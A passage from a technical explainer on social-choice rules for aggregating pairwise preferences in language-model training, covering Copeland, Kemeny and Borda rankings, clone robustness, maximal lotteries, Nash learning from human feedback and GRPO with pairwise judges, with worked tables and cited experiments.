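| F | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.488 |
| G | 45% | – | 60% | 45% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.503 |
| H | 45% | 40% | – | 60% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.490 |
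| J | 45% | 55% | 40% | – | 51% | 0.50 | 0.478 |
| K | 70% | 49% | 49% | 49% | – | 0.25 | 0.543 |

F has the most majority wins and K the fewest, so Copeland ranks F first and K last. The Kemeny ranking is K, F, G, H, J. If all pairs count equally, it contradicts 45.3% of judgments, while the best ranking that starts with F contradicts 48.7%. Kemeny puts K first because K's 70% win over F outweighs its three losses, each by 51% to 49%. People with consistent rankings could hold these preferences, since every triple passes the test described earlier.

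The soft Copeland loss ranks K first at both extremes of λ because K has the highest mean win probability and leads the Kemeny ranking. The Copeland winner, F, ranks fourth when λ is large and second when it is small.

The loss may still be useful when λ is small, because Kemeny's rule also ranks a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, moving it to the top would increase the ranking's agreement with the judgments. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) shows more generally that a Kemeny ranking can reverse a majority preference only between responses in the same majority cycle. Without tied pairs, the same is true of Copeland, so the two rules can disagree only about the order of responses within such cycles.

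Training on this loss is harder than fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large set of responses. The curve s is also flat at both ends, so if two responses are far apart in the wrong order, the verdicts between them do little to correct the error, whereas the logistic loss corrects such errors most strongly. Ge and colleagues also found that the best ranking a linear reward model can produce may contradict a unanimous preference.

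An and colleagues tested their losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. They measured how often the Copeland winner received the highest reward, and how many pairs the rewards ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner reliably when the majorities were stable, but was sensitive to near-ties. The Bradley–Terry fit often missed the winner when preferences were cyclic or nearly tied.

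These results can't establish that soft Copeland follows Copeland's rule rather than Kemeny's. The two rules choose the same response whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and they give the same complete ranking when the majorities are transitive. Telling them apart would require cyclic preferences for which they choose different winners, like those in the table.

An and colleagues also report that the Bradley–Terry rankings were far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from a single transitive set of utilities. This is hard to explain by the choice of voting rule, because if the preference probabilities increased with the gap in utility, strong stochastic transitivity would hold and an exact Bradley–Terry fit would give the Kemeny ranking. The difference would then have to come from sampling noise or incomplete optimization.

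## How the choice of opponents changes the target

A response's score is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over opponents y' drawn from a distribution μ, so the training target depends on both Ψ and μ. The opponents may come from the reference model, several other models, or the policy as it trains. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, μ can't change the ranking of responses. If it doesn't hold, μ can change which response ranks first, even with the same judges and the same Ψ.

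### Three copies of a weak response

Take the table of A, B, C and D again, and suppose the set of responses contains C more than once, in slightly different words that judges treat identically. The mean win probabilities of the other three are then:

| Response | One copy of C | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.5500 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.650 | 0.7125 | 0.750 |
| D | 0.616 | 0.7120 | 0.769 |

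With three copies of C, D replaces B as the Borda winner, although the judges' preferences haven't changed. Extra copies of C raise the scores of both B and D, but D gains more because it beats C 99.9% of the time, while B beats C only 90% of the time. In general, D overtakes B once μ draws C slightly more often than B and D combined.

Mean log-odds also depends on the opponent distribution μ. D leads when opponents are weighted equally, but B overtakes it if μ draws C less than about 9% as often as B and D combined.

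A still beats every other response by majority, so it still comes first under Copeland. The same is true of any Condorcet winner, but the rank of other responses can depend on which opponents are included. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three tie under Copeland, but adding a copy of B puts A first, with two wins out of three.

An opponent that isn't a copy can also have this effect. In the earlier example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, red has the highest Borda score although three of five people like blue best. Green is nobody's favourite, but without it, blue would beat red by three votes to two and come first.

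Near-copies are hard to avoid with language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each paraphrased many times. The number of paraphrases depends more on how developers sampled and filtered the responses than on what people prefer.

### Robustness to near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this concern into a formal requirement. Represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its text embedding. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

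- The new response and its neighbour get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The requirement assumes accurate preference probabilities, since with noisy data an extra response could legitimately add information.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that a regularized Bradley–Terry fit fails this test. The fit ranks responses by Borda score, and in the four-response table, adding one exact copy of C shrinks B's lead over D in fitted reward from 0.11 to almost nothing. The effect of a near-copy approaches that of an exact copy as it gets closer to C, so no distance is small enough to make the change negligible.

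The fitted rewards can depend on μ even when no responses are copied. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proved that they change with the distribution that generated the comparisons unless the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This follows from the identity behind the Borda theorem, which says that each response's predicted and actual win shares are equal on average over μ. If the same rewards were the best fit for every μ, these averages would have to be equal under every weighting of the opponents. That is possible only if the predicted and actual win shares are equal for every pair of responses, which means the Bradley–Terry model is true.

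Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the set. They multiply the loss for a comparison between y and y' by w(y) · w(y'), and the penalty on the squared reward of y by w(y).

The paper's example places three responses at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The weights of the first two responses fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone, and the increase would be smaller if the copy were closer to the original.

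The weighted fit ranks each response y by its mean win probability against opponents y', weighted by w(y'), or Σ w(y') · P(y ≻ y'). If three copies of C share the weight that one C had, the scores return to their original values and B is first again. The proof of robustness also assumes that judges' rewards change only gradually across the space. A text embedding might not guarantee this, since adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while moving its embedding very little.

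The method still depends on μ, but it replaces the dataset's accidental μ with a deliberate one. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which opponents are spread evenly over the response space. Halpern and colleagues add that the result still depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of that space. These choices can decide the winner. If C sat alone in a large empty region, with more weight than B and D together, D would come first even without any copies.

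Procaccia and colleagues tried both losses on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. The researchers made the topics unusually distinct, and they say the experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

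### When the opponents come from the policy

Online training draws opponents from the current policy, so the scores change as the policy learns. Group-based training does this when it compares samples from the policy with one another.

Suppose the policy starts by giving A, B, C and D equally often. B has the highest mean win probability and C has by far the lowest, so early training mainly reduces C's share. But B leads only because C is included. Among A, B and D alone, A has a mean win probability of 0.55, B 0.525 and D 0.425. If these three are equally likely, A overtakes B when C's share falls below 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

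Since no fixed score describes this kind of training, one has to ask where it could come to rest. Game theory gives an answer. Let one player choose a policy π and another choose π', and let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that judges prefer a response from π to one from π'. The first player wants this to be high and the second wants it to be low:

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Neither player can guarantee more than 1/2, because the other could copy its policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees 1/2. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

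Social choice theorists know this policy as a maximal lottery. It is a distribution p over responses that satisfies

Σ over y of p(y) · P(y ≻ y') ≥ 1/2 for every response y'.

A lottery only needs to be checked against single responses, because any opposing policy is a mixture of them. The conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly for a short list of responses. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. There is almost always only one maximal lottery. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), there is exactly one if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two options.

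### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose training language models towards this equilibrium, a method they call Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts P(y ≻ y'). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appeared in the data, so μ doesn't affect it. With limited data, μ still affects which predictions are accurate.

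Both players pay the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Against a fixed opponent π', the best reply then follows from the formula derived earlier, with P(y ≻ π') as the score. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so it must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Munos and colleagues proved that exactly one policy satisfies this. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose better options more often, but not always.

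The table compares this equilibrium with training against fixed, equally weighted opponents. The reference policy is uniform, and τ is 0.1 for win probabilities and 1 for log-odds.

| Response | Win probability, fixed opponents | Win probability, equilibrium | Log-odds, fixed opponents | Log-odds, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.6% | 42.5% | 10.5% | 35.4% |
| B | 47.8% | 34.7% | 19.1% | 33.9% |
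| C | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| D | 34.1% | 20.5% | 70.0% | 28.8% |

A leads under both transforms at equilibrium, but under neither when the opponents are fixed. The equilibrium result still depends on the penalty. For win probabilities, if τ is above about 0.18, the policy keeps enough of C for B to stay ahead. At τ = 0.01, A's share is about 98%.

### Why Ψ stops mattering when there is a Condorcet winner

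The earlier theorem by Shi and colleagues implies that, as the penalty vanishes, the equilibrium becomes A alone under all three transforms (the logit, the identity and the step). If we subtract Ψ(1/2) from every payoff, a tie has a payoff of zero. A win by some margin and the corresponding loss then have equal and opposite payoffs, so the value of the game is zero. A player who always gives A gets a positive payoff whenever the opponent gives anything else. Any other policy therefore loses on average to A and can't guarantee zero.

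This argument uses only the sign of each payoff. The size of a win matters only with fixed opponents, with a penalty that isn't negligible, or when there is no Condorcet winner. (The logit also needs every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1.)

### What happens in a cycle

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 55% of judgments, B to C in 60%, and C to A in 80%. Judges with consistent rankings could produce these figures. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins over 50% are 5 points for A against B, 10 for B against C, and 30 for C against A, so A's share is 10/45, B's is 30/45 and C's is 5/45.

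| Response | Mean win probability | Lottery from win probabilities | Lottery from log-odds | Lottery from majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 22% | 20% | 33% |
| B | 0.525 | 67% | 70% | 33% |
| C | 0.600 | 11% | 10% | 33% |

C has the highest mean win probability but the smallest share of the first two lotteries. Its high mean comes from beating A by a wide margin, and an opponent has no reason to play A often. B is hard to exploit because its only loss is narrow.

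The choice of Ψ matters here too, because the step function ignores the size of the margins and gives all three the same probability. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that Fishburn's original definition allowed any odd function of the majority margins, including their sign.

All three transforms still keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. This set generalizes the Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues proved that the equilibrium stays inside it if a win and the corresponding loss cancel out, as they do for all three transforms. For transforms that are continuous at 1/2, this condition is also necessary. The guarantee can fail in practice because some preference models predict probabilities for "y over y'" and "y' over y" that don't add up to 1. Averaging the predictions over both orders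 restores the sum.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that any such mix includes at least three. A mix of two can't be an equilibrium, because a majority prefers one of them and the policy would do better by dropping the other. Training on a fixed score with a vanishing penalty would instead settle on a single response, even when majority preferences form a cycle, unless several responses tied for the highest score.

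### Why self-play may not settle

The obvious way to look for an equilibrium, repeatedly training the policy against its latest version, can fail to find one. In the cycle above, a policy that always gives A would move to C, then to B, then back to A. Averaging over this loop doesn't give the equilibrium either, since the average gives each response a third of the time and the equilibrium gives B two thirds of the time.

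Smaller steps don't help. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · P(y ≻ π)), where η is the step size, and then rescales. Let p be a maximal lottery that gives every response some probability, so that it wins exactly half against any opponent. One update changes the divergence KL(p ‖ π) by

log Σ π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) − η · P(p ≻ π).

The second term is η/2. The log of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents, so the first term is at least η · P(π ≻ π), which is also η/2. So the divergence never falls. It rises, and the policy spirals outwards, unless all the responses do equally well against π.

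The average of all the policies along the way can still converge if the steps shrink suitably. For a language model, though, this means storing and sampling from many old versions. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the policy towards the reference before each step:

1. Form a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
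2. Score each response by its win probability against this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probabilities by exp(η · score) and rescale.

They proved that with suitable step sizes the latest policy itself converges to the penalized equilibrium, and that its divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. This guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 exact updates to bring the bound down to 0.1, and real training steps are only approximate.

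The version for language models has a setting that runs from pure self-play at 0 to a fixed reference opponent at 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* notes that equilibrium policies may be less tied to the distribution that produced the data, but that keeping opponents close to that distribution may also have some benefit.

Munos and colleagues tested several settings on text summarization, with PaLM 2, a large Google model, as the judge. A setting of 0.125 produced summaries that the judge preferred to those from self-play 59% of the time, and to those from training against the fixed reference 84% of the time. Self-play also beat the reference more often than training against the reference did, winning 98% of comparisons rather than 94%. This is probably because nearly every decent summary beats a weak opponent, so improvements add little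 to the win rate and the penalty outweighs them. They didn't tune each method separately, and they caution against treating the results as a ranking of methods.

### Random answers, jumps and near-copies

One objection to a maximal lottery is that it leaves the answer to chance. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and in a cycle a majority would have preferred some other answer to whichever one they get. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes the reply that "nothing could be fairer" than such a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* adds that in a perfectly balanced cycle, noise in ordinary training would put one response slightly ahead, and the model would then favour it for no good reason. Language models also already sample their answers. These replies seem adequate for a question about favourite colours, but less so for medical advice.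 Medical questions would hopefully have a Condorcet winner, which the lottery would always pick.

The lottery's stability depends on where the majorities lie. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people in nearly equal numbers whose combined preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium shifts smoothly as the numbers change, while the response with the highest fitted reward switches abruptly. But the lottery can also jump. In the cycle above, if A's share against B fell from 55% to 50.1%, B would get 75% of the probability, but at 49.9%, B would beat both others and get 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that shifts in the population can move the lottery noticeably even if no majority changes direction.

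A lottery can also lower a response's probability when that response becomes more popular. If A's share against B rose from 55% to 60%, A's probability would fall from 22% to 20%, because the larger margin between A and B raises C's probability.

Maximal lotteries handle exact copies better than any of the three fixed-opponent scores, because a copy only splits its original's probability and doesn't change the probabilities of other responses. Halpern and colleagues object that an approximate copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original. For instance, if 50.1% of judges prefer a lightly edited version of the Condorcet winner to the original, and the edited version also beats everything else, it takes all the original's probability. Each version's probability changes completely, but a user would hardly notice. If the original lottery was unique, the combined probability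 of the two versions approaches the probability the original had alone as their results against the other responses converge. Larger shifts require a tie or near-tie among the other responses.

The broader case for maximal lotteries rests on the combination of properties they satisfy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that no other method satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. The first means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group would choose it too. The second is a stronger form of the protection against copies. (Maximal lotteries also come with a guarantee about average welfare, which a later section covers.)

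### Proportional alternatives

A lottery that mixes responses when preferences form a cycle still always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the minority gets nothing. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, one of which slightly more than half the population prefers. Without a penalty, both reward-based training and Nash learning always give that response, and a tiny shift in opinion would make both always give the other.

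Kim and colleagues propose that each response's probability should be at least some fixed fraction α of the share of people who like it best. No method can do this and also always give the Condorcet winner, since 49% of people might like another response best, and that response would then need some probability. Changing Ψ in the game doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth transform can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even if the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model.

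Perfect proportionality would mean picking a person at random and giving their favourite response. Pairwise data aren't enough to implement this rule, because populations with different favourites can produce the same table of pairwise results. If half of people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, but the favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second.

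The table does, however, limit how many people can like a response best. If 60% of people prefer something else to it, at most 40% can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore compute

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ y') over opponents y',

and make each response's probability proportional to u(y). For the original four-response table, the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.001 for C and 0.40 for D, which add up to 1.401. The policy gives A 39.3% of the time, B 32.1%, C 0.1% and D 28.6%. Every response is guaranteed at least 1/1.401, or 71%, of its share of favourites, whatever that share is.

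This rule avoids some of the lottery's defects. A response can't lose probability by becoming more popular, and a group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. An added parameter lets developers shift the policy gradually towards the response with the largest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

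Proportionality lowers the win rate. Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional policy beat a uniformly random choice 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward-based training and 77% for Nash learning. However, it gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while the other two methods gave some people's favourite no probability.

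The guarantee was much weaker in an experiment that trained a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours. Against the original model, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons and DPO won 86%, but even the proportional version gave the worst-represented colour only 9% of its share. The methods differed little on a dataset of ordinary instructions, partly because another model had to judge which group each answer would suit.

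## Pairwise judges as rewards in group-based reinforcement learning

Several recent systems have a judge model compare the policy's own responses during training and use the results directly as rewards. Most of them build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2024. The usual steps are these:

1. Sample K responses to one prompt from the current policy.
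2. Have the judge compare them in pairs. Eight responses form 28 pairs.
3. Turn the table of results into one reward per response, such as its win rate.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and, usually, divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of the others, in proportion to the advantage.

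Older methods train a second network to predict what reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

### What normalization removes

Suppose the group consists of the four responses A, B, C and D from earlier, and the judge's preference probabilities are those in the table. The normalized advantages are then:

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | 0.10 | 0.42 | −1.62 | 1.10 |
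| Mean win probability | 0.27 | 0.81 | −1.70 | 0.62 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.29 | 0.79 | −1.70 | 0.62 |
| Copeland | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages, so it no longer matters that the mean log-odds span more than five points while the other two scores span at most one. The Bradley–Terry fit, which stretches the gaps between Borda scores, becomes almost identical to mean win probability.

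Normalizing the scores within a group preserves their relative spacing. One update raises D's probability most under mean log-odds and lowers it under Copeland. All the scores give the same advantages only in a group of two, where the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1 whether the judge prefers the winner 51% or 99% of the time.

Normalization also gives every group the same influence unless all its rewards are equal, because the squared advantages in a group average exactly 1. A group of nearly identical responses therefore pushes the policy as hard as a group with clear differences.

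### Win rates as rewards for images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation for a failure in training image generators. They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with a reward model that scored each image separately. The scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model drove the generator towards unnaturally dark images and another towards oversaturated ones. Scores within a group were often nearly equal, so dividing by their small standard deviation turned trivial differences into large advantages, an effect they call "illusory advantage".

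In one method, a judge compares every pair among eight pictures, and each picture's win rate is its reward. With one verdict per pair, the win rate is both the Borda and the Copeland score. On a 600-prompt benchmark from the same paper, the untrained generator scored 61.3. Training on scores given to each picture separately raised this to 63.6, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5.

The two trained models differ in their judge as well as their reward. As a control, Wang and colleagues kept the original reward model, converted its scores into win rates by comparing the scores of every pair of images, and trained on those. The control scored 64.3, so 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain came from using win rates and the other 5.1 from the pairwise judge. The control also drifted much less towards dark images, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative rewards are the main source of stability.

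Small standard deviations seem to be only part of the explanation, though. Win rates vary more than clustered scores, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both the same spread, so only their spacing differs. If the judge picks a winner in every pair and its verdicts contain no cycles, the eight win rates always run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, however similar the pictures are. The best picture then gets an advantage of 1.53, whereas one outlying score among eight could get up to 2.65. Win rates may therefore help by limiting the influence of the pictures that a flawed reward model overrates most.

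Trivial differences can still produce large advantages. Suppose a judge that allows ties compares every pair among eight responses and calls all but one pair a tie. The winner of that pair gets an advantage of 2, more than a response that wins all seven of its comparisons in a fully ranked group. Cycles have a similar effect because they bring the win counts closer together. If a quarter of the triples in a group of eight are cyclic, which is the average for random verdicts, each extra win adds 1.7 times as much advantage as it would with no cycles. Some versions of GRPO avoid both problems by not dividing by the group's standard deviation.

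Comparing all pairs takes more judge requests and more time than scoring each picture. With eight pictures per group, Wang and colleagues needed 112 requests per training step instead of 32, and computing rewards took 7 seconds instead of 3. With 16 pictures, they needed 480 requests instead of 64, and computing rewards took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Knockout tournaments

A judge needs more time per comparison for long research reports, so *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons with a knockout tournament. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, uses web searches to write eight reports on a question. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compares them in random pairs against a checklist written for that question. The winners advance, and each win earns a point. One knockout takes seven comparisons. The method repeats it with reshuffled pairs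 and adds up each report's points.

In the first round, a response's chance of winning is its mean win probability, because its opponent is random. Later opponents have already won a match, so later points depend more on results against strong responses. If each match among A, B, C and D is decided at random with the probability in the table, a knockout gives B 1.03 points on average, D 0.92, A 0.85 and C 0.20. This is the Borda order, although the gap between D and A is a smaller share of the overall spread than in the Borda scores. If the judge always picked the response that the majority prefers, A would win every knockout.

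The table compares knockouts with judging all pairs. The scores come from a benchmark of research reports, and the hours are for the first pass through the training data.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training hours | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
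| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues highlight that three knockouts scored 6 points higher than all pairs after the first pass, with a quarter fewer judge calls. They suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. But by the second pass, three knockouts had gone from best to worst and four had gone from nearly the worst to the best. Each figure comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could account for much of these differences. The same judge model also scored the benchmark, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences.

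The evidence that comparisons beat separate scores is stronger. Five methods that scored each report on its own averaged 39.0 after the first pass, though they needed only 11.5 hours. One of them caught up by the second pass, scoring 50.7.

### Bradley–Terry scores within a group

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to supply a training signal that is sometimes missing on software tasks. Each attempt to fix a bug gets a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

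Their system has the policy judge its own attempts, comparing only those with the same test result. For judging, the policy is given a correct solution that it did not have when it made the attempts. It picks the better attempt in each pair and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives the verdict a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The system then fits regularized Bradley–Terry scores to the weighted verdicts. Because the weights vary, ranking attempts by score can give a different order from ranking them by number of wins.

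To turn the scores into rewards, the system standardizes them, sets those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, compresses the rest with an S-shaped curve, and rescales them so that the largest in absolute value is 0.15. It then adds the result to the test reward. This adjustment is too small for a failed attempt to receive a higher reward than a successful one. In the main experiments, the researchers adjusted only the rewards of failed attempts.

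Little of the original Bradley–Terry scale remains after this. The middle band doesn't filter out groups of equally bad attempts, because standardization comes first and, unless all the scores are equal, always leaves some outside the band. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the limit of 0.15 also has no effect in a group where every attempt failed. The limit does matter with a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the mean of the other rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

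Adding bonuses based on the pairwise verdicts to the test rewards raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 32.1% to 34.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained for 400 steps. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained for 270 steps, the share rose from 34.4% to 35.5%, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gains, so the verdicts carried information. The experiments don't show whether Bradley–Terry scores work better here than plain win rates.

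### What within-group win rates optimize

Within a group, win rates and Copeland scores always average 1/2 and mean log-odds always average 0, so the mean reward can't rise however much the policy improves. Yang and colleagues therefore measured progress on an outside benchmark.

The policy can still learn, for a reason that Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, make precise. Take the version of GRPO without the division, and let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect when the rest of its group comes from the current policy. Let ext(y) be the total reward that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in the group. To raise the group's mean reward, an update would have to favour responses with a high own(y) + ext(y). They proved that GRPO instead favours responses with a high

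own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1).

The second term comes from the baseline. The group mean includes the other responses' rewards, so a response that lowers those rewards also lowers the baseline it is compared with. If each reward depends only on its own response, ext(y) is the same for every y and has no effect.

With win rates, every win for y is a loss for another response, so ext(y) = K/2 − own(y). The sum own(y) + ext(y) is constant, which is why no update can raise the mean reward. The quantity that GRPO follows becomes

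K/(K − 1) · own(y) − a constant,

where own(y) is the probability that y beats a fresh response from the policy. Using win rates alone is therefore harmless, as Gao and colleagues put it, because each response still gets credit for beating its opponents.

The factor K/(K − 1) matters when developers add another reward, such as one for correct formatting. In a group of eight, the win rate counts 14% more than intended relative to the other reward, and in a group of two it counts twice as much.

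A reward for being different from the rest of the group has the opposite problem. When two responses differ, both earn the bonus, so ext(y) rises with own(y) and GRPO subtracts part of the bonus. The bonus keeps 3/7 of its proper weight in a group of eight and none in a group of two.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. GRPO with groups of two moved almost all of the model's answers to a single option and raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator that adds ext(y) instead of subtracting it lowered the error to 0.08. The researchers did not train on win rates, but they confirmed the formula for constant-sum rewards by exact calculation on small examples.

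*Ordinal Credit Assignment* describes the same update as a form of self-play. The other responses in a group are independent samples from the policy, so a response's average result against them is an unbiased estimate of its win probability against the policy. The expected update is therefore one step towards beating a frozen copy of the current policy, and the next step uses a copy of the updated policy.

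If each response has a fixed quality and the better response in a pair always wins, only a policy that gives the best responses is stable under this process. Before training reaches such a policy, the best response may lose probability for a while if a mediocre one is common and beats most of the rest.

When the judgments contain no loops, which are the residual from the earlier least-squares fit, each response's expected win rate is its fitted score minus the policy's average score, and the updates raise that average. If there are loops, no function of the policy increases with every update, and the policy can circle an equilibrium, as in the self-play discussed earlier.

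### A higher win rate with a lower mean reward

An action by a software agent or a robot can have random consequences, whereas a chat response is a fixed text. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its mean reward is −1.1. If the judge compares outcomes, the risky action wins 90% of the time, and training on win rates shifts the policy towards it. Mean log-odds and Copeland would also favour it, because all three methods use only the probability of winning, not the size of the rewards.

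Ordinary GRPO failed in the same way when given the actual rewards, choosing the risky action in all 20 runs. The cause was again the division by the standard deviation, which in a group of eight prevents any advantage from falling below −2.65, so a loss of 20 counts only a few times as much as a gain of 1. Without the division, training led to the safe action. Replacing win rates with true rewards therefore fixes the problem only if developers also remove the division.

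The same paper tested comparisons on simulated control tasks, giving each action credit based on how the rest of its run compared with other runs from the same moment. On a spacecraft-landing task, comparisons did as well as GRPO with numerical rewards, scoring 262 against 252, while fitting a reward model to the same comparisons scored only 205. But on a running task, a standard method with numerical rewards and a learned baseline scored about three times as high as comparisons.

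### Which judging errors do the most harm

The effect of a judge's errors depends on where they fall. In the landing task, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* reversed about a quarter of the verdicts in different ways:

| Errors | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 262 |
| Spread evenly over all pairs | 70 |
| Concentrated on close pairs | 258 |
| Caused by a preference for one position | 250 |

Evenly spread errors that reverse a quarter of wins and a quarter of losses halve the expected advantage but leave the noise unchanged. Errors on close pairs barely affect the clear comparisons. Position bias adds only noise if the order of presentation is random. Subtracting a small model's prediction of the result, based only on the starting positions, brought the score with evenly spread errors back to 259. When Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the verdicts in image training, their benchmark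 score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9.

Errors on close pairs can still do harm when the judge has only close pairs to compare. In a further test, the spacecraft also had to come to rest on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the task's numerical reward. A small Gemini model ranked text descriptions of the landing attempts. Before training, it picked the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. But early in training almost every attempt ends in a crash, and the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. In all five training runs, the spacecraft crashed every time.

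With fuller descriptions, 99% of the runs that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for the numerical reward. Even then, only 27% landed, compared with 92% with error-free comparisons. The judge remained close to chance on crashes of similar severity.

### When a judge's probabilities are inconsistent

Some judges return a probability for each pair instead of a winner, and these probabilities can conflict with one another. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the probabilities from the two orders of presentation to remove position bias, but the averaged probabilities may still be inconsistent with any single set of scores.

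If a judge's probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, its general level of confidence doesn't affect how the responses are ranked. A temperature T, which represents that level, divides every log-odds value by T. The fitted scores are then divided by T too, so their order stays the same. Even rounding every probability to 0 or 1 keeps the order.

Inconsistent probabilities lose this protection. Treat the table of A, B, C and D as the output of one judge, and change only its temperature:

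| Temperature | Mean win probability of A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (less confident) | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.252 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.184 | 0.616 |
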